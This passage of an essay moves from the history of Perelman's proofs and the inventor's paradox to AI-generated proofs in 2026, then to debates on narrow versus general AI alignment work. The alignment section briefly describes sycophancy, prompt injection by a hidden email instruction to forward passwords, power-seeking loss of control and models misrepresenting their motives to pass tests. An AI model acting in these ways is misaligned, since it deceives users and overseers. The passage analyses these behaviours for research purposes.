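| Hyperbolic limits and incompressible tori | No | Yes |
| Collapsing theorem | No | Yes |
| The entropy W | No | No |

As Kleiner and Lott explain, the reduced volume can replace W in the long proof as well as in the short one.

In their notes, the sections that both proofs need take up about 100 pages, and the further sections for geometrization a little under 40. Neither figure includes the finite extinction theorem or a full proof of the collapsing theorem. In their book, Morgan and Tian devote seventeen chapters, more than 350 pages, to background and the construction of the flow with surgery, and then about 70 pages to finite extinction, which Perelman had covered in seven. Page counts are a crude measure of difficulty, but Tao also calls the extinction results "somewhat simpler in nature" than Perelman's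 first two papers.

A proof of the Poincaré conjecture alone can skip the study of late times, the hyperbolic pieces and the collapsing theorem. This mattered in practice because nobody had published a proof of the collapsing theorem in 2003. The part shared with the proof of geometrization becomes only slightly simpler. Perelman mentions one simplification, which is that the lengths and constants that control surgery can stay fixed instead of changing from one time interval to the next, since we know in advance roughly when the flow will end.

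### Checking the proofs

Perelman's papers were so condensed that experts needed about three years to be sure of them. Kleiner and Lott posted notes on the first paper in June 2003 and on the first two in September 2004, and made the full notes more widely available in May 2006. They found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, all of which could be repaired with Perelman's own methods. Their notes concentrate on the general theorem and refer readers elsewhere for finite extinction and the proof of the collapsing theorem.

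Huai-Dong Cao and Zhu covered both conjectures in a paper of more than 300 pages that appeared in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics* in June 2006. They proved geometrization using Shioya and Yamaguchi's theorem, and pointed out that this gives a second proof of Poincaré's conjecture. Kleiner and Lott complained that the paper used their work without credit. Cao and Zhu apologised, published an erratum, and changed the title and abstract in a revised version to make clear that they gave Hamilton and Perelman full credit for proving Poincaré's conjecture.

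Morgan and Tian posted their book in July 2006. It was the only one of the three accounts limited to the Poincaré conjecture and the closely related cases in which the flow ends. They believed that the results needed for geometrization were in place, but would not declare it proved until other mathematicians had examined those arguments as closely as the ones for Poincaré. Their 2008 paper filled in the proof of the collapsing theorem but only outlined some of Perelman's late-time estimates. A second book with the remaining details followed in 2014. In 2015, they corrected an error that Abbas Bahri had found in their account of finite extinction. The correction did not affect the theorem.

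By October 2006, Tao was certain that Perelman's argument was essentially complete and correct. Mathematicians thus accepted the special theorem a few years before they had several full written proofs of the general one, even though Perelman had announced the general one first.

Perelman won a Fields Medal in August 2006 and declined it. On 18 March 2010, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced that he had won its million-dollar Millennium Prize for resolving the Poincaré conjecture, one of seven problems it had listed in 2000. Geometrization was not on the list. Perelman declined this prize too, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own.

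### What the long proof made possible

Geometrization answered the first of Thurston's 24 questions, and mathematicians had answered most of the others by 2012. Some of those answers did not use the Ricci flow. In 2004, for example, Ian Agol, and independently Danny Calegari and David Gabai, settled a central question about infinite hyperbolic manifolds. Ricci flow helped answer Thurston's second question, about finite groups of symmetries. The flow from any starting metric is unique, so it preserves the metric's symmetries. In 2009, Jonathan Dinkelbach and Bernhard Leeb arranged the surgeries to preserve them too. They proved that every finite group of symmetries of a closed spherical or hyperbolic manifold is equivalent to a group of rigid motions. Older work had covered the other geometries.

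Geometrization also leads to an algorithm that can decide, at least in principle, whether any two closed 3-manifolds are homeomorphic. Greg Kuperberg gave a detailed proof of this in 2015. The Poincaré conjecture alone would only help to recognise the 3-sphere.

Agol proved in 2012 that every closed hyperbolic 3-manifold has a finite cover that is Haken. Jeremy Kahn and Vladimir Marković had shown in 2009 that every such manifold contains surfaces whose unshrinkable loops remain unshrinkable in the manifold. These surfaces may cross themselves, but a Haken manifold must contain one that does not. Papakyriakopoulos had removed crossings from discs by lifting them to covers, and Agol needed a finite cover where lifting would remove the crossings from one of these surfaces. Nicolas Bergeron and Daniel Wise built a space out of cubes based on how many such surfaces cross one another. Agol then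 used Wise's theory of these spaces to prove that the finite cover exists.

The theorem also implies that every closed hyperbolic 3-manifold has a finite cover made by gluing together the two ends of a thickened surface, like the manifolds Thurston had first taken for counterexamples. Agol's proof applies only to hyperbolic manifolds, but it is enough to answer Thurston's whole question, because by geometrization the other manifolds he asked about belong to classes for which topologists already knew the answer.

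Other mathematicians returned to the question of whether the surgeries in the Ricci flow eventually stop. Perelman had withdrawn his claim that they do, and Kleiner and Lott still listed the question as open in 2013. In 2014, Bamler proved that if the surgeries are accurate enough, there are only finitely many, and after the last one the curvature at time t is at most a constant divided by t.

Perelman had also hoped to replace surgery, which involves arbitrary choices about where and how to cut, with a single natural flow that continues through singularities. Kleiner and Lott constructed such flows in 2014 by making the surgeries smaller and smaller and taking a limit. In 2017, Bamler and Kleiner proved that each starting metric has only one such flow and that the flow varies continuously with that metric, which let them run the flow on a whole family of metrics at once. By 2019, they had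 proved that on every quotient of the round 3-sphere, any continuous family of diffeomorphisms can be deformed into a family of rigid motions. Allen Hatcher had proved this for the 3-sphere in 1983, and Bamler and Kleiner's method also gives a new proof of his theorem. Their work builds on the theory of singularities shared by both of Perelman's proofs and does not need the hyperbolic pieces or the collapsing theorem.

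## When the general problem is easier than the special one

A mathematician who is stuck on a problem can sometimes make progress by trying to prove more. The mathematician George Pólya called this the inventor's paradox in *How to Solve It* (1945): "The more ambitious plan may have more chances of success." Thurston similarly hoped that his geometrization conjecture would guide research better than Poincaré's. But a plan can be more ambitious in several ways, and not all of them helped with the Poincaré conjecture.

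### What Pólya and Hilbert wrote

Pólya's example starts with sums of cubes. Since 1 + 8 = 9 = 3² and 1 + 8 + 27 = 36 = 6², we might guess that the first n cubes always add up to a square. This is hard to prove as it stands. If we know only that the first three cubes add up to some square, we can't tell whether adding 64 will give another. Adding 64 to 36 gives 100, a square, but adding 64 to 25 gives 89, which is not.

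The squares that appear are those of 1, 3, 6 and 10, which are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. The stronger claim is that the first n cubes add up to (1 + 2 + … + n)², or (n(n + 1)/2)². The nth square on this list and the next differ by (n + 1)³, so adding the next cube always gives the next square.

Pólya's advice applies only when the ambitious plan rests on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present". Here the vision is the pattern 1, 3, 6, 10. Someone who tried to prove more without noticing a pattern like this would just have a harder problem.

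David Hilbert discussed the same choice in a Paris lecture four years before Poincaré asked his question. Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, said that we often fail to solve a problem because we have not found "the more general standpoint" from which it is one link in a chain of related problems. But he added that specialisation plays "a still more important part than generalization". In most cases, he suggested, we fail because we have not fully solved some easier problem, so we should find that problem and solve it with concepts that we can later generalise. He also warned that looking for methods without a definite problem in mind is mostly in vain.

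One of his examples supports both pieces of advice. Ernst Kummer was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. This very special problem led him to invent ideal numbers. Richard Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker then extended the theory far beyond the number systems Kummer had studied, and it became central to modern number theory.

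### Why a stronger claim can be easier to prove

Mathematicians often prove a statement about every whole number n by induction. They check it for n = 1, then show that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. The lecture notes *Mathematical induction* (2010) apply this method to the claim that

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < 2.

The claim is true, since the sum never exceeds 1.645, but a direct induction fails. If we know only that the sum so far is below 2, it might be 1.9999, and the next term could take it past 2.

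The induction works if we try to prove that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n.

1. When n = 1, the sum and the bound are both 1.
2. If the claim holds for n, then after we add the next term the sum is at most 2 − 1/n + 1/(n + 1)².
3. The new term, 1/(n + 1)², is smaller than 1/(n(n + 1)), which equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1).
4. The new sum is therefore less than 2 − 1/(n + 1), which is the claim for n + 1.

From n = 3 to n = 4, for example, the bound rises by about 0.083 but the sum rises by only 0.0625. The notes explain that a stronger claim requires us to prove more at each step but also lets us assume more.

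When it isn't obvious which stronger claim to try, a failed proof can reveal it. The notes give an example from the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. If Fₙ is the nth Fibonacci number, then Fₙ² + Fₙ₊₁² = F₂ₙ₊₁. For example, 2² + 3² = 13. When we try to prove this by induction, we also need 2FₙFₙ₊₁ + Fₙ₊₁² = F₂ₙ₊₂. When we try to prove that, we need the original identity for n + 1. Neither induction works alone, but if we assume both identities for n, we can prove both for n + 1.

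The Poincaré conjecture does not fit this pattern exactly. The direct induction fails because the bound "less than 2" at one step does not imply the same bound at the next, whereas simple connectedness is preserved throughout Perelman's argument. The Ricci flow changes the metric but not the topology, and surgery cuts a simply connected manifold into simply connected pieces. The proof therefore does not require considering manifolds that are not simply connected.

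One step in the proof comes closer to a case where the general problem is easier than the special one. To show that surgeries cannot accumulate in a finite time, Perelman had to prove extra facts about the geometry in each time interval because he needed them for the next. The result is a stronger claim about the flow, but it doesn't cover more manifolds, and the proof needs it even for manifolds where every loop can shrink to a point.

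### Three ways to be more general

Logically, the special problem can't be much harder than the general one, since any proof of geometrization, together with the six steps given earlier, proves Poincaré's conjecture. But a proof of the general statement can be easier to find. A mathematician can look for a proof by making the statement stronger, by widening the class of objects, or by choosing a method that ignores the special hypothesis. These three approaches often go together, but they help for different reasons.

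The bound 2 − 1/n is a stronger statement about the same sums. Similarly, "every simply connected closed 3-manifold has a round metric" looks stronger than "every simply connected closed 3-manifold is homeomorphic to the 3-sphere", although each easily implies the other. The metric version was more useful because it gave mathematicians something to construct.

A proof may need a wider class of objects if it keeps producing objects outside the original class. When Thurston cut up a closed Haken manifold, the pieces had boundaries, so he could not have carried out his induction with closed manifolds alone. But Ricci flow with surgery does not take simply connected closed manifolds outside their class. The wider class helped with Poincaré's conjecture by giving Thurston the examples from which he inferred what should be true of simply connected manifolds.

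Hilbert had used a wider class in his own research on invariants. An invariant, such as b² − 4ac for a quadratic, is an expression in the coefficients of a polynomial that stays the same when we change the variables in certain ways. Paul Gordan had shown by long calculation that, for two variables, we can build all the invariants from a finite list. Hilbert proved this for any number of variables using a theorem about polynomials in general. According to the encyclopedia article *Hilbert, David*, he finished the subject by viewing it "under a broader aspect" rather than by solving all its problems.

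Adding the numbers from 1 to 99 is a familiar example of how a method can ignore the details of a problem. Pairing 1 with 99, 2 with 98 and so on gives 49 pairs that each add up to 100, with 50 left over, so the total is 4,950. The method uses only the fact that the numbers are evenly spaced. Knowing which of them are prime adds information about the list but doesn't help find the total.

This kind of generality best fits the Poincaré conjecture. Simple connectedness led topologists to study loops and self-crossing discs, but the hardest steps of Perelman's proof do not involve loops. The short proof uses simple connectedness only after the flow with surgery is under control.

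Someone can use a method that doesn't depend on simple connectedness even if they aren't trying to prove the general theorem. Hamilton's 1982 paper used one, but covered only manifolds of positive Ricci curvature. Still, someone who sets out to prove something about every 3-manifold has to look for such methods, because most 3-manifolds are not simply connected. Someone working only on Poincaré's conjecture can assume simple connectedness at every step and may take a long time to discover that the assumption doesn't help.

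### Hindsight and failed generalisations

We know about Perelman's proof because it worked. To find out how often generalising helps, we would also need to count the attempts that failed, and most of those are never published. It is also easy to describe almost any successful proof afterwards as a case of something more general.

It is also common for a general problem to be easier than a special one. Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox* collects examples, but also points out that solving the special problem first may suggest the general one and its answer. The page calls this the "Inventor's Paradise". More examples of either pattern would not tell us which to follow on the next problem.

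Generalising can also turn a true statement into a false one, as happened with Whitehead's supposed theorem of 1934 about open manifolds. It can even make a solvable problem unsolvable. In his 1900 lecture, Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, although methods exist for many special types of equation.

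The strongest counterexample is in dimension four. Freedman classified the closed four-dimensional manifolds in which every loop can shrink to a point, which is also the hypothesis of Poincaré's conjecture. Dropping that hypothesis, as Thurston did in dimension three, makes the problem unsolvable. No algorithm can classify all closed four-dimensional manifolds, because their fundamental groups can be too complicated.

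Thurston had good evidence that dimension three was different. By the time he published his conjecture, he had the list of eight geometries, a proof for Haken manifolds and many worked examples, so he met Pólya's condition. But he could not have known that the Ricci flow would be the missing method. A reasonable person in 1982 might have accepted his evidence and still doubted that anyone would prove the general conjecture first.

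OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 provides a rare, though partial, record of failure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372. It claimed full solutions to about 234 of these (63 per cent) and solutions to special cases of about 100 more (27 per cent). In those 100 or so, the model could solve a special problem but not the general one. This is the usual situation, and the inventor's paradox is interesting because it is an exception. The figures do not show how often the model succeeded by trying to prove something more general than it had been asked to prove.

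### The Kakeya conjecture

Work on the Kakeya conjecture in 2025 and 2026 gives a more recent test. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. About a century ago, Abram Besicovitch showed that a Kakeya set in the plane can have zero area. The conjecture is that every Kakeya set still has the same dimension as the space it lies in, under a definition of dimension that allows fractions.

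To picture this in three dimensions, we can thicken the segments into tubes of width δ. There are about 1/δ² clearly different directions, and each tube has volume about δ², so the volumes add up to about 1. The tubes may overlap a great deal, but the conjecture implies that the volume of the region they cover shrinks more slowly than any fixed positive power of δ as the tubes get thinner.

Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in *Volume estimates for unions of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture* (2025). They replaced the assumption that the tubes point in different directions with a weaker one, that no convex region contains too many of them. The proof has to compare thin tubes with the fatter tubes around them. If two thin tubes point in similar directions but lie far apart, the fat tubes around them are nearly parallel, so the original assumption can fail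 at the larger scale. A condition on convex regions is easier to maintain when the scale changes. This is closer to the induction example than Perelman's proof is, because the special hypothesis can stop holding after a step of the argument.

Wang, Zahl and Larry Guth produced a streamlined proof in 2026 (cited in *The Work of Hong Wang*, 2026). By October, specialists were treating the three-dimensional case as settled. *Maximal directional singular integrals* (2026) describes it as solved but lists a stronger version, the maximal conjecture, as open in every dimension three or higher.

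OpenAI then announced two extensions within three weeks of each other. Its 6 October release included claimed proofs of the maximal conjecture in dimension three and the Kakeya conjecture in dimension four. Neither proof had a version in Lean, the proof-checking system. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines the methods in the release, finds that the four-dimensional proof depends on a three-dimensional estimate by Guth, Wang and Zahl. If the proof is correct, work on the three-dimensional problem helped solve the four-dimensional one, as Hilbert recommended.

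On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture that covers every dimension at once. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. A wave that starts out spread over a large sphere can focus near the centre and briefly become very high there. The conjecture limits how much of this focusing remains when we average over a period of time.

We can state the limit using the Lᵖ norm of a wave, which is the pth root of the total of its height to the power p. A larger p gives more weight to peaks. In three-dimensional space with p = 4, the norm of a wave of frequency R can grow by a factor of roughly R^(1/2) at a single moment, but by only about R^(1/4) on average over time. If R is a million, these factors are about 1,000 and 32.

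Earlier work had shown that the local smoothing conjecture implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which implies the restriction conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture (Xiangyu Wang, *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, 2026). The link exists because we can build waves from narrow packets that travel along thin tubes. If tubes in many directions could crowd into too small a region, the packets could reinforce one another there too strongly.

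Most earlier attempts to prove local smoothing moved from one scale to the next through a series of inequalities. OpenAI's proof instead constructs a quantity from the wave that is conserved in a space with extra variables. It then uses this quantity to set up an auxiliary equation whose solution controls the wave's height. Xiangyu Wang suggests that this may work because the conserved quantity includes the interference between waves, while each inequality in the older method could lose some of that information. Perelman's W had a similar advantage because it remained informative at every scale.

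In local smoothing, a stronger statement in every dimension also settled a weaker one that people had been proving one dimension at a time. But OpenAI's proof also needed a special hypothesis, the flatness of ordinary space. In three-dimensional space, the conjecture predicts the full benefit of averaging for every p from 3 upwards. Jean Bourgain and Ciprian Demeter had proved this for p of at least 4. Shengwen Gan and three colleagues reached 3⅓ with a method that also works on curved spaces, and on some of those nothing below 3⅓ is possible. A method that ignored flatness could therefore never have reached 3.

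Dropping the assumption of simple connectedness added little difficulty to Perelman's proof, but local smoothing would have been impossible to prove without assuming flatness. Researchers have to find out which hypotheses matter, and in both cases they did so only after a great deal of work on particular problems.

According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng, the model wrote the proof on 18 October and a Lean version was ready the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published the result and left researchers to explain it. Xiangyu Wang's guide for specialists, prepared with help from ChatGPT and Claude, followed in November. It identifies the central steps and compares them with a simpler known argument. The proof therefore became at least partly understandable within weeks.

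### Proofs that computers have checked

Other AI-produced proofs of 2026 show that checking a proof and understanding it can be very different tasks.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum number to grow only barely faster than n, but the model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more pairs. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, shortened it and wrote a commentary. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes one of them, Thomas Bloom, as saying that people still had a vital role in "digesting, and improving" it.

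The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as water, were harder to deal with. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with its speed growing without limit while the external force on the fluid stays smooth. OpenAI constructed an example of such a breakdown, so it did not need the critical and coercive quantity that Tao had identified as missing in 2006.

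People had been approaching the problem through easier versions. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found singularities in a version of the Euler equations with an irregular external force. The Euler equations leave out the fluid's viscosity. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were also working on the full problem with AI tools when OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents on it for 88 hours.

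The result was a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said there was a consensus that the proof was correct because the Lean code had passed its checks. But he said the paper did not yet teach mathematicians much, and James Maynard said it had been very difficult to get any understanding from it.

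The paper and the code do not match, either. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that some of the paper's statements are stronger than what the Lean code proves, so the code cannot guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs.

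For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no conventional paper to compare. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. The sum in the induction example approaches the function's value at s = 2. Mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros, apart from an easily described set, lie on one line. The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

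Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

According to Techno-Science (2026), the reviewers confirmed that the code proves the original hypothesis without extra assumptions. Separate checking programs accepted it, and Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. The proof also extends to a more general version, but the report does not explain whether Alpöge and Claude needed the general version to prove the original. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute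 will not consider awarding its prize until the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the result.

### Can a proof nobody understands be a stepping stone?

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to "lighthouses", which help mathematicians explore but are not destinations. What people learn from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, so he thinks pursuing solutions alone is now "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term.

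The history of Poincaré's conjecture supports part of this. Bing's studies of badly behaved spaces helped Freedman in dimension four, and Papakyriakopoulos's methods gave Haken and Thurston a way to cut up manifolds. If somebody had produced an unreadable but certified proof in 1905, topologists might have developed these tools later or not at all. But we can't test that, and mathematicians might have used the time saved to find something better.

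How much an opaque proof helps depends on what the next problem requires, which is sometimes only the theorem's statement. Mathematicians have long proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and if Alpöge's proof is correct, those theorems now hold whether or not anybody can follow it. Similarly, we can deduce the Kakeya conjecture from local smoothing without knowing the proof of local smoothing.

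The statement of the Poincaré conjecture would have been little help in proving Thurston's, because it implies nothing about hyperbolic manifolds or most of the others that Thurston's conjecture covers. Perelman's proof helped with the general problem because other mathematicians could use parts of its method on manifolds where some loops cannot be shrunk to a point.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, discusses an OpenAI proof that picks up where one of his own papers left off. He thinks he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but without an explanation he would still not know why the approach made sense or what else it could prove. A mathematician needs to know both to use the method on another problem.

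They may come later, since experts took about three years to work through Perelman's papers and NPR spoke to mathematicians about Navier–Stokes only two weeks after the announcement. AI models might also learn to reuse methods from proofs that no person has read. But in August, in remarks quoted by the Simons Foundation, Tao attributed AI's success in mathematics to "very mature theories and textbooks", and people wrote those by digesting earlier proofs. OpenAI's four-dimensional Kakeya proof fits his description, since it uses an estimate from a proof that Guth, Wang and Zahl had already simplified for other people to read.

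## Narrow subproblems and the general problem in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, face a choice that resembles the one between Poincaré's question and Thurston's. Some work on particular faults in current models, such as chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever their users believe. Others think most of this work will be useless for systems far more capable than people, and want researchers to work directly on the general problem. The two sides have argued for years, largely in posts and comments on web forums, and experiments in 2026 have added some evidence.

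### What it would mean to solve the general problem

In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines solving the problem as meeting four conditions. His definition concerns superintelligent AI, meaning systems far better than any human expert at almost every mental task.

- *Safety*: they avoid losing control. In a loss of control, AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
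- *Benefits*: they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases.
- *Creation*: they build superintelligent agents, which pursue goals by taking actions of their own.
- *Elicitation*: they can safely get these agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

Pursuing the benefits of superintelligent agents can lead to a loss of control. Only a loss of control counts as failure, and people can prevent it in several ways. They have *avoided* the problem if nobody ever builds such an agent. They have *handled* it if they build the agents but can trust them only with certain tasks, such as mathematics, or only in a sealed environment. They have *solved* it only when the agents can safely do most of the useful things they are capable of.

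This goal is less demanding than the ones some researchers set. It does not require methods that work for the most powerful AI possible, methods efficient enough that careful developers can keep up with reckless ones, or a permanent end to the danger. Carlsmith leaves these harder goals for later because he expects people to have help from safe superintelligent AI by then. He reasons that if people can't find a way to build still more powerful systems safely with that help, they would not have found one alone.

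### Two narrow subproblems

A narrow subproblem is a bounded task, such as removing one kind of failure from current models. One example is sycophancy, where a model gives up a true answer because the user believes a false one. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sycophantic model agrees. Another example is prompt injection, where a model asked to summarise an email might obey a hidden instruction in the email to forward the user's passwords. Both are among the ten failures that Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) study in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

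Researchers can measure failures like these by giving a model a thousand such emails, counting how often it obeys the hidden line, then changing the training and counting again. The general problem has no comparable test. Nobody has a superintelligent system to examine, and a system that misrepresented its own motives, one of the dangerous behaviours on Carlsmith's list, might pass any test it was given.

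### Wentworth's route to Los Angeles

In *so you want to make marginal progress* (February 2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against most narrow work. He imagines seven friends who have to plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without online maps. Alice takes on the main question of which highway to use for most of the trip. She needs time, so the others start on smaller parts of the plan.

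One friend works out a route between Monterey and San Luis Obispo, two towns near the coast. Another looks for roads that lead south from the car park, a third works backwards from the hotel, and a fourth finds a petrol station about halfway, in Paso Robles. Then Alice discovers that they should take Interstate 5. All four friends have wasted their time, because the interstate runs well inland of the coastal towns, has its own petrol stations, and is quickest to reach by driving east at first.

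The other two have not. One bought snacks, which are welcome on any route. The other saw on the map that only two easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles, on Interstate 5 and the coast road. She planned a way to the hotel from each, so her work was useful as soon as Alice decided.

Wentworth calls Alice's question the bottleneck, the hard part that holds up everything else. Whoever solves it can disrupt the other plans without much harm, because a new petrol station is easy to find. Everyone else's solutions must fit the solution to the bottleneck, which they don't yet know. If they ignore this, he argues, their contribution will probably be worthless rather than small. He writes as if this could be any field, but admits in a footnote that he means AI alignment.

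A commenter objected that someone who thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that Alice will choose Interstate 5 can sensibly look for petrol stations along it. Wentworth agreed, but said the difficult case is when nobody knows the main routes and there could be a great many. Work on today's language models is a bet on one route, and it succeeds if the first dangerous systems are built in much the same way.

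### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied under Wentworth's post that many fields have no central bottleneck. His main example was AI capabilities research, where researchers improve many largely independent parts of a system and the gains multiply. If one change makes training 20 per cent more efficient and an unrelated change adds 30 per cent, together they make it 56 per cent more efficient (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Greenblatt also listed medicine, mechanical engineering, education and computer chess. Each of these fields has had upheavals that made earlier work obsolete, but they are rare, and he saw no clear reason to expect one in alignment before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

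Wentworth answered that fields like these do have hard central problems, but somebody has already solved them and only the small parts remain. He said alignment hasn't reached that stage, and thought it "extremely obvious" that its methods would change fundamentally before superintelligence arrives.

His answer is hard to test, because if every field that advances by small steps counts as one whose central problem is already solved, no field can be a counterexample. A mechanical engineer in the same discussion offered more useful evidence. When engineers develop a new product such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually finding out what the robot has to do, because even the best design fails if the requirements are wrong. In highly standardised work, the requirements are known and many small improvements matter more. By this account, whether alignment resembles computer chess depends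 on how well its requirements are understood, and for superintelligent systems they are not well understood.

The two men then discussed whether people could hand the general problem over to AI. Greenblatt thought people might not need fundamentally new methods before they could pass all technical and strategic work to AI systems that outperform humans at every mental task. He thought they could decide whether to trust such an AI by looking at its judgement in other matters, without having to check that its alignment research would hold for later systems. He guessed that careful and laborious use of current strategies could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent.

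Wentworth replied that safely handing the work to an AI already requires solving the core of the general problem. The AI might produce what he calls slop, meaning research that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. Its more powerful successors would also have to stay aligned, as would their own successors. Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true of handing the work to aliens or to another group of humans. Wentworth said yes for aliens, and that for humans it depended on the details.

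Each had conceded something by the end. Wentworth accepted that someone could deliberately keep using today's methods all the way to superintelligence and refuse every opportunity to change them, though he thought this very unlikely and was unsure it would work. Greenblatt agreed that the most extreme future systems would probably use something other than machine learning. Their remaining disagreement is close to the point on which Carlsmith lowered the standard. Researchers need methods only for the first safe superintelligent systems if those systems can take over aligning their successors, and current methods have some chance of applying to those first systems. But if people can't tell good alignment research from slop, they can't rely on that help and need to understand much more of the general problem first.

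### Guessing which work will be useful

Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Wentworth's post, accepted that most side problems may lead nowhere but thought a field could still be right to work on them. If nobody knows which small result will be needed, many people have to try many things to find the one that works, even though other attempts will fail. Somebody else compared science to a map that shows the roads but not the intersections. Drivers have to go down each road to see whether it meets the next one, so those who report a dead end also help, though they get little credit.

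Wentworth answered that it is hard to predict which research will be useful, but that some is predictably worthless. The best test he knows is whether a result would still be useful under many different solutions to the main problem. He added that the argument for trying everything sounded like motivated reasoning, because researchers would like to believe that all research is valuable.

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) had already described how a field might drift towards easy problems. In its example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the evidence that people see. She learns why this is hard, realises she has made no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against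 each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but visible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on problems that give visible results. Wentworth calls this streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth acknowledges that his story would explain why researchers choose easy problems whether those problems are useless or the right ones to work on. He also assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and apologises for speculating about what his colleagues are thinking, so the post is not evidence about the value of anyone's work.

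Sotala suspected the opposite bias. In the circles he knew, everyone seemed to want to solve the key bottleneck, and too few people did the routine observation that theories depend on. He gave a simple model in which the number of useful observations limits the number of theoretical discoveries. Once that limit is reached, an extra theorist competes for a discovery that somebody else would have made, while an extra experimenter makes new discoveries possible. Theorists get more prestige, so too many people may choose theory. Sotala said he didn't know whether this was true of alignment.

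Some narrow work may be worth doing even if it contributes nothing to the general solution. A commenter on the road trip proposed an eighth friend, the Time Buyer, who looks for measures that will fail against the hardest version of the problem but delay disaster until Alice has finished.

### Soares on the hard part

In a post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether each of his colleagues' plans deals with a difficulty he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will quickly begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on, and that its alignment won't extend in the same way. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but once humans had general intelligence, they invented birth control. They stored most of what they later learned to do in their culture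 and textbooks, where natural selection could do little to correct it.

One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, even a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, so the plan assumes a solution to the problem it is meant to help solve.

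A second plan is to train another system, a reader, alongside the first to report what the first one knows. Soares expects the first system to develop new concepts during the turn, and the reader may be unable to interpret them. The first system's new abilities may also come from outside the training process, which would make them hard to correct through training. If the reader becomes capable enough to keep up, it needs to be aligned as well.

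Soares thinks better of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and says people should put more effort into it, though he doubts the tools will be good enough in time. He also credits Wentworth with attacking the actual problem but doubts the approach will succeed. He does not object to narrow work as such. He says solving the sharp left turn is necessary but not sufficient, and he endorses work on other real problems, but he complains that almost nobody is working on the sharp left turn.

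Soares wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of his colleagues, and he warns that he may be misrepresenting them. One imaginary colleague, loosely based on the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, tells him he is overconfident and that a little cleverness in training might be enough. Soares replies that he has already considered many clever ideas and expects them to fail.

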